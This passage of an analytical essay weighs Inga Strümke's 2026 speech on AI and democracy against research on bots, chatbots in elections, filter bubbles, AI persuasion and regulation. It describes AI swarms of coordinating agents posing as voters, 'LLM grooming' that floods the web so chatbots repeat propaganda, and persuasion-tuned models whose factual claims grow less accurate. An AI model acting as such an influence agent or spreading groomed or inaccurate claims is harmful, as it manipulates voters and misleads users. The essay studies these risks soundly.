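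Cyabra did not answer Faktisk.no's questions. Because the company chose the 12 examples itself, the four errors among them do not establish that a third of the 269 profiles were real, though a company would normally choose its best examples. The errors also do not rule out that some profiles were fake. Sivertsen told Faktisk.no that nobody could verify the findings, because Cyabra had not published its method or explained what it counted as a bot.

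He also explained why bots are difficult to detect. Researchers look for behaviour that suggests a machine, such as posting around the clock or reposting the same profiles at regular intervals. If they flag everyone who posts more than 50 times a day, they catch many busy humans, but if they raise the limit to 1,000, they miss the bots that imitate people well.

Language models make this worse. The Expert Group notes that they make it easy to vary the language from one fake account to the next, which removes one of the clues. Researchers now use the term "AI swarm" for a group of accounts run by AI agents that coordinate with each other and adapt to the replies they get, without a person writing each post. A good swarm would look much like Chris and Martin, so a filter strict enough to stop it would also silence more real voters. The 2024 numbers are weakest as evidence against this form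 of Strümke's argument, because they can't include swarms that nobody recognised. The same difficulty makes it hard to show that a swarm has affected an election.

In her October 2026 prize speech, which Akademikerne published, Strümke said that activity had disappeared from many political accounts on X when Ukrainian drones hit Russian data centres two weeks earlier. She gave no source or number. To test the claim, researchers would need a list of suspect accounts drawn up before the strike and a comparison with similar accounts run from elsewhere. Even a clear drop would show only that somebody operated the accounts through Russia, not that AI wrote the posts or that voters believed them.

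### Chatbots in the 2026 elections

By 2026 voters were also asking chatbots political questions, which gave propagandists another possible target. Someone who fills the web with enough propaganda might get chatbots to repeat it, a tactic known as "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model). The tactic requires many web pages but no human readers, so it would suit a propagandist with enough computers.

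In *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), working for a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, looked for LLM grooming during Latvia's parliamentary election that year. They analysed 18,263 answers to election-related questions from four AI search assistants (Claude, Gemini, OpenAI Search and Google's AI Overviews) and checked how often the answers cited sources that a hostile state owned or influenced.

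| Language of the answer | Share citing such sources |
|---|---|
| Russian | 34.6% |
| English | 9.8% |
| Latvian | 4.0% |

The share did not rise before the election, as it probably would have if someone had been running a campaign to influence the vote. The Pravda network, a covert set of websites that spreads pro-Kremlin material, accounted for only 1% of the hostile citations. Most went to openly Russian state media and institutions. In an earlier test, researchers gave four chatbots 13 prompts on Kremlin-linked themes and also found little support for the grooming theory, the Australian university UTS (2025) reports.

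This counts against the theory that volume wins, at least with chatbots. It is still not very reassuring for Russian-speaking voters in Latvia, because the assistants rarely told users that a source belonged to a state. The pattern was similar in Sweden's 2026 election, where 20.9% of Russian-language answers cited such sources. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants find sources, so the problem can arise without an attacker. The answers were generally factual, and the citations don't show that anyone changed their vote.

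The American midterm elections in November 2026 were the first federal elections in which millions of voters used AI tools to find political information, according to *Kunstig intelligens skaber nye problemer ved det amerikanske valg* (2026), in which the Danish fact-checking site Tjekdet recounts a report by the news agency AFP. Experts in the AFP report thought this mattered for the information voters encountered before the election.

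A campaign with 1,000 tailored messages still has to find people to read them. A voter who asks a chatbot about a candidate is already looking for an answer, so whatever the chatbot picks up from the web reaches at least that voter without any campaign paying for distribution.

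## Shared reality, persuasion and power

Strümke's argument about democracy in her prize speech of October 2026 is broader than a warning about deepfakes. It also applies when a voter asks a chatbot about a candidate and gets an answer that no other voter sees, even if every word of that answer is true.

She compared AI to the pandemic, a disruptive event that made hidden assumptions visible. (It showed, for example, how important school is as a place to meet.) Now that AI is a consumer product, she said in the text that Akademikerne published, it is doing the same to the assumptions behind democracy. She named three:

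- Some actions cost time, skill or labour, which is what she means by friction.
- People have a fairly similar picture of the world and take part in one public debate.
- Human labour limits how much persuasion anyone can carry out.

In her account, personalised content has invalidated the second assumption and language models have invalidated the third. The third assumption is a special case of the first.

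### What friction did

Strümke gave no example of friction apart from persuasion, but public consultations are a good one. Anyone in Norway may comment on a proposed law. Suppose a ministry receives 300 letters and an official spends ten minutes on each, or 50 hours in total. If people on both sides start using language models and send 30,000 letters, reading them takes 5,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work. The ministry can't read them all, even if every letter is truthful and comes from a real citizen who agrees with it.

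The ministry also loses a rough measure of how much people care. Writing a letter by hand took an evening, but a letter that took 20 seconds shows only that the sender had a mild opinion.

But friction also kept people out. A lawyer at an industry association could always write a polished submission during working hours, while a night-shift nurse who struggles with written Norwegian usually could not. A year after ChatGPT's release, the Norwegian Board of Technology (Teknologirådet) and the national human rights institution (NIM) wrote in *Generativ kunstig intelligens og ytringsfrihet* (2023) that generative AI worsens existing problems in the digital public sphere and creates new ones, but also creates new opportunities for free expression. They noted that people can use these tools without any special knowledge or skill. Strümke's claim that democracy has rested on friction can be true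 even if the friction was unfair, but anyone who wants to bring it back has to say who would bear the burden.

### One debate or hundreds of thousands

Strümke said that people can now live with whichever description of reality they like best, and that there are "hundreds of thousands of public debates that nobody has an overview of". Two months earlier, the Conservative politician Nikolai Astrup had raised a similar concern, arguing that alternative realities on social media undermine the basis for a well-functioning democracy and an informed public debate (Astrup (2026), in *Sosiale medier er blitt en alvorlig trussel mot demokratiet*). Astrup was writing about social media in general. Chatbots take the problem further, because a journalist can read a hostile Facebook group, but conversations with a chatbot are closed to the public, as Teknologirådet and NIM point out.

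The idea of a single shared debate comes partly from memories of an unusual period. For much of the twentieth century, many Norwegian newspapers belonged to or supported a political party, so Labour and Conservative households could read quite different accounts of the same strike. They shared NRK, which had a monopoly on broadcasting until 1981. Strümke's wording allows for some of this, since she said only that pictures of the world were "quite" synchronised.

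Research on filter bubbles, in which personalisation leaves people seeing mostly what they already agree with, gives her limited support. Nyhan, Settle, Thorson and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, found that the median American Facebook user got about half of what they saw from politically like-minded sources. When the researchers cut that share by about a third for some 23,000 users during the 2020 election campaign, the users' political attitudes did not measurably change.

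In a related experiment, Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues (2023) switched off the recommendation system for some Facebook and Instagram users for three months and showed them the newest posts first. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* reports no significant effect on polarisation or political knowledge.

These results count against the idea that feeds quickly turn moderate people into extremists, but Strümke makes a different claim. Two people can have balanced feeds and the same moderate opinions without having seen a single story in common all week. Three months is also short compared with growing up on TikTok, and both experiments took place before chatbots became popular.

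The Norwegian figures that Kalsnes cited on news from social media measure where people find news, so they do not settle the matter either. A teenager may see a clip from NRK on TikTok. A better test would be to ask a random sample of Norwegians every month which of the main news stories they had heard of. If Strümke is right, the overlap between their answers should shrink over the years, and fastest among the young.

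### Are language models better persuaders?

Strümke said that "research now shows" that language models are better than humans at persuading people. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) is the study that comes closest to her wording. In it, 900 people took part in short online debates against either another human or GPT-4, the language model behind ChatGPT at the time. Some opponents received basic facts about the person they were debating, such as age, education and political affiliation.

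When GPT-4 had those personal facts and one side was more persuasive than the other, GPT-4 was the better persuader 64.4% of the time. The odds were therefore 64.4 to 35.6, or 1.81 to 1, which the researchers also report as an 81% increase in the odds. Without the personal facts, GPT-4 did not do significantly better than the humans. The humans it was compared with were ordinary participants who had never met the other person, so a good canvasser or a friend would have been a harder test.

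Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) ran much larger experiments for *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, with 76,977 participants in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Personalisation made little difference here. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasive effect by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. The most persuasive models persuaded by filling their answers with factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made those claims less accurate. The main comparison was with people who had not had a persuasive conversation, so despite its size the study provides little evidence on whether machines are more persuasive than humans.

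Strümke's sentence is therefore too general, although it is based on real research. It also doesn't address how much this matters outside a study, where nobody pays voters to sit through a political conversation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a conversation moves a person's opinion ten points on a 100-point scale and that one voter in 50 has such a conversation. Average opinion then moves by 0.2 points. That could still decide a close election, if the effect lasted until polling day and nobody ran a similar campaign for the other side.

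A company with millions of chatbot users could change its model's instructions and reach all of them within a day. Teknologirådet and NIM observed in 2023 that the companies decide what limits to place on their models, how those limits work and what the public is told about them. Persuasion then becomes a question of who controls the chatbot, and the second half of Strümke's speech begins with that question.

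### Did the accounts on X fall silent?

The drone strikes that Strümke linked to the silence on X did happen. They hit three data centres belonging to Yandex, often called Russia's Google, between 8 and 11 October 2026, according to i24NEWS's *Ukraine hits Yandex data centers; Zelensky claims fewer bots, hate speech online* (2026). The next day President Volodymyr Zelensky said there was less hatred on social networks "because there were fewer bots".

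A widely shared chart seemed to prove that Russian bot activity had collapsed. It came from Cloudflare, a company that detects and blocks automated visits to websites, and showed automated traffic from Yandex's network down by about 94%. Holnburger (2026), in *Sand im Getriebe der Desinfomaschine?*, explains that "bot" here means any program that visits a website. The figures do not cover social bots, which are accounts that imitate people in order to influence opinion. According to America 2.0's *The Russian Bot Collapse Report* (2026), the traffic came mostly from Yandex's search crawler, the program that reads web pages for its search engine. Users also shared graphs showing fewer posts with certain political phrases, but i24NEWS reports that some of these graphs included an incomplete day.

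Two Ukrainian organisations examined social media activity directly. The monitoring company LetsData found no support for the claim in the networks it follows, which kept to their usual weekly pattern (Vivdych (2026), in *Disinformation monitor LetsData*). CAT-UA later found indirect signs of a partial dip. Pro-Kremlin messaging fell on 8 and 11 October on three of the five topics it tracked (Vivdych (2026), in *Did drone strikes on Yandex slow Russian bots?*). This is the best evidence on Strümke's side, but it is weak. It covers topics rather than accounts, and 11 October was a Sunday, so interpreting that drop requires knowing how much such messaging normally falls at weekends.

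The evidence does not support what Strümke said, which is awkward because her speech was about people choosing the description of reality they like best. CAT-UA's result came three weeks after the speech, but Holnburger's article and DiResta's *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?* (2026) came out eight days before it. DiResta points out that much of the apparent confirmation came from people's feeling that social media had become more pleasant. Holnburger blames the story's spread on misunderstood terms and wishful thinking.

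X could probably settle the question, since it can see where its users log in from and outsiders cannot. EU law lets researchers request data from large platforms, but Holnburger writes that the procedures are slow and platforms often refuse. DiResta says that shrinking access to data makes such claims harder to check.

### The system and the technology

Strümke told her audience that she often says the system the technology works in is scary, not the technology itself. She said AI helps concentrate power and capital and shapes society in ways she doubts a majority would have chosen. She also warned of ever closer ties between large technology companies and governments.

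The Yandex strikes support this point better than the one she used them to make. According to America 2.0, when three of one company's data centres failed, disruption spread to payments, taxis and food delivery, and banks, shops and the Russian railways reported outages.

Her distinction between system and technology works well for recommendation systems. Teknologirådet and NIM describe how platforms earn money by tracking users and building profiles for advertisers, while their algorithms spread whatever holds each user's attention. A public library could use the same mathematics to suggest books and would have no reason to hold people's attention for as long as possible. The distinction works less well for friction, because a language model owned by a Norwegian municipality could write 30,000 consultation letters as easily as ChatGPT. Better owners would not solve that problem.

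Strümke made her harshest remark about recommendation systems in the 2024 interview with NTNU. "This is worse than coercion," she said, because the services know people so well that people "simply can't resist". The experiment by Guess and colleagues supports part of this, since users spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram once the recommendation system was off. The comparison with coercion is still wrong in one respect, because a TikTok user can delete the app without being punished, however hard that may feel. Strümke seems to mean that people resent being forced and may fight back, but rarely resist something they enjoy.

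Strümke had left Facebook herself, or at least said she would. Norsk Regnesentral's *KI-ekspert* (2024) records the headline of the corrected *KK* reprint from June 2024 as "AI expert: – Now I'm deleting Facebook". Later that year she told NTNU that she hardly used social media any more, except Instagram. Meta owns both services and runs recommendation systems on both, so her case shows that people can resist these systems but tend to do so only partly.

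### Traffic rules and free speech

Strümke looks to regulation as well as willpower. In the NTNU interview she defended the AI Act, the EU law that sets stricter rules for more dangerous uses of artificial intelligence and bans some uses altogether. "We could also ignore traffic rules," she said, and let everyone drive as fast as they wanted until something went badly wrong. She said she was no fan of regulation for its own sake. When the journalist asked what would stop China or the United States from having looser rules, she answered "Nothing", but added that American states already had 58 AI rules between them and that other countries often end up copying the EU, holding up a USB-C cable as an example.

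The comparison is good in one respect, because a country that builds no AI models can still regulate their use, just as Norway applies its speed limits to every car on its roads, wherever it was built. But police can measure a car's speed from the roadside, whereas only the company running the platform knows exactly why a user saw a particular video.

The AI Act may also do less about addictive feeds than the interview suggests. It bans manipulative AI only where the manipulation causes or is likely to cause significant harm, and spending an hour longer on YouTube than planned would probably not qualify. The EU's Digital Services Act is more relevant because, according to Holnburger, it obliges large platforms to investigate and address the risks they create for society.

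Norway is outside the EU, so the AI Act takes effect there only after the country incorporates it into the EEA Agreement, which ties Norway to the EU's single market, and into Norwegian law. In June 2025 the government sent a draft law out for consultation, aiming to have it in force by late summer 2026.

Rules meant to protect a shared public debate would conflict with freedom of expression much sooner than rules about AI in hospitals. Teknologirådet and NIM ask whether machine-generated speech deserves the same protection as human speech, and whether the state may restrict it because a machine made it. In practice, machine and human speech are hard to separate. If a nurse has ChatGPT turn her notes into a letter to the ministry, the opinion is still hers, and a limit on machine-written letters would restrict her as well as spammers.

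The measures they discuss include watermarks on AI-made content, stricter demands on the companies, better training in judging sources, and support for edited news media. Watermarks would help against deepfakes but wouldn't help when people see different true stories. Support for edited media comes closest to Strümke's second assumption, because a newspaper's front page, unlike a feed, can be the same for all its readers. This support also doesn't restrict anyone's speech, but it works only if people read the newspaper.

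### Norway's room to act

"Norway influences no part of global AI development," Strümke said in the speech, adding that she was describing what the country does, not what it could do. She wanted Norway to steer itself in the direction it wants as well as protect itself. The restrictions on AI in primary schools show that the state can act without any say over how OpenAI trains its models, although these restrictions are mostly protective. She did not set out a programme, but said that a few research institutions here and there would not be enough.

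Ishita Barua, a doctor, associate professor of AI at the University of Agder and head of the company Engram, thinks that Europe has the resources but has not dared to use them. In an interview with kode24 (Eliassen, 2026, *Norge i kappløp mot USA og Kina*), she calls capital Europe's biggest "flex" and complains that Europeans are too intolerant of failure to attempt really ambitious projects. She wants Norway to create its own DARPA, the American defence research agency behind the early internet, and to spend at least 3% of GDP on research and development. She considers it unrealistic to compete with the United States and China on their terms, but believes that Europe can build an innovative culture without "tech oligarchs".

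Barua and Strümke agree that Norway has little influence today. Barua treats this mainly as a problem of investment, and Norway has money to invest. Its sovereign wealth fund owns on average about 1.5% of the shares in the world's listed companies, including Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. The fund can vote at their annual meetings, so "no part" is a slight exaggeration. But Mark Zuckerberg's special shares give him a majority of the votes at Meta, so even a very large investor there cannot decide much.

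Barua also sees Europe's strict rules as a selling point for sensitive data. Her example is that Amazon can charge more for services from European data centres, because customers feel safer with their data stored in Europe. The extra money, however, goes to an American company. The Norwegian social network Hudd set out to compete directly with Facebook, but kode24 reports that it is struggling financially and has cut three employees and 10 to 15 consultants.
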